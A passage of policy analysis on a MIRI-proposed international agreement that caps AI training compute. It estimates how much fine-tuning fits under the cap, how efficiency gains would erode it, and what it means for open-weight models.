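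10^23 / (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^11

or about 160 billion tokens, without breaking the limit. Reinforcement learning would get through fewer, because the model also has to generate its own attempts. The limit would probably prevent the largest post-training efforts by AI companies, but most of the fine-tuning that outsiders do today would fit well below it. Scaffolds need no training and would be unaffected by it.

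The limit on new models would also weaken if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. DeepSeek's updated R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times what the agreement would allow. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a developer could legally train an equally good model after about 15 months. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research that makes training more efficient, as well as training itself. The restrictions on research would be hard to enforce because a researcher can test many ideas on a few chips.

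Alexander notes that a few safety groups have proposed policies incompatible with open-weight AI, though they treat this as a side effect, not a goal. MIRI's proposed agreement would prevent the release of new open-weight frontier models because it would ban training them. But the best weights published before it took effect would remain the best open-weight models for as long as it held, and governments would have to keep defending against them.
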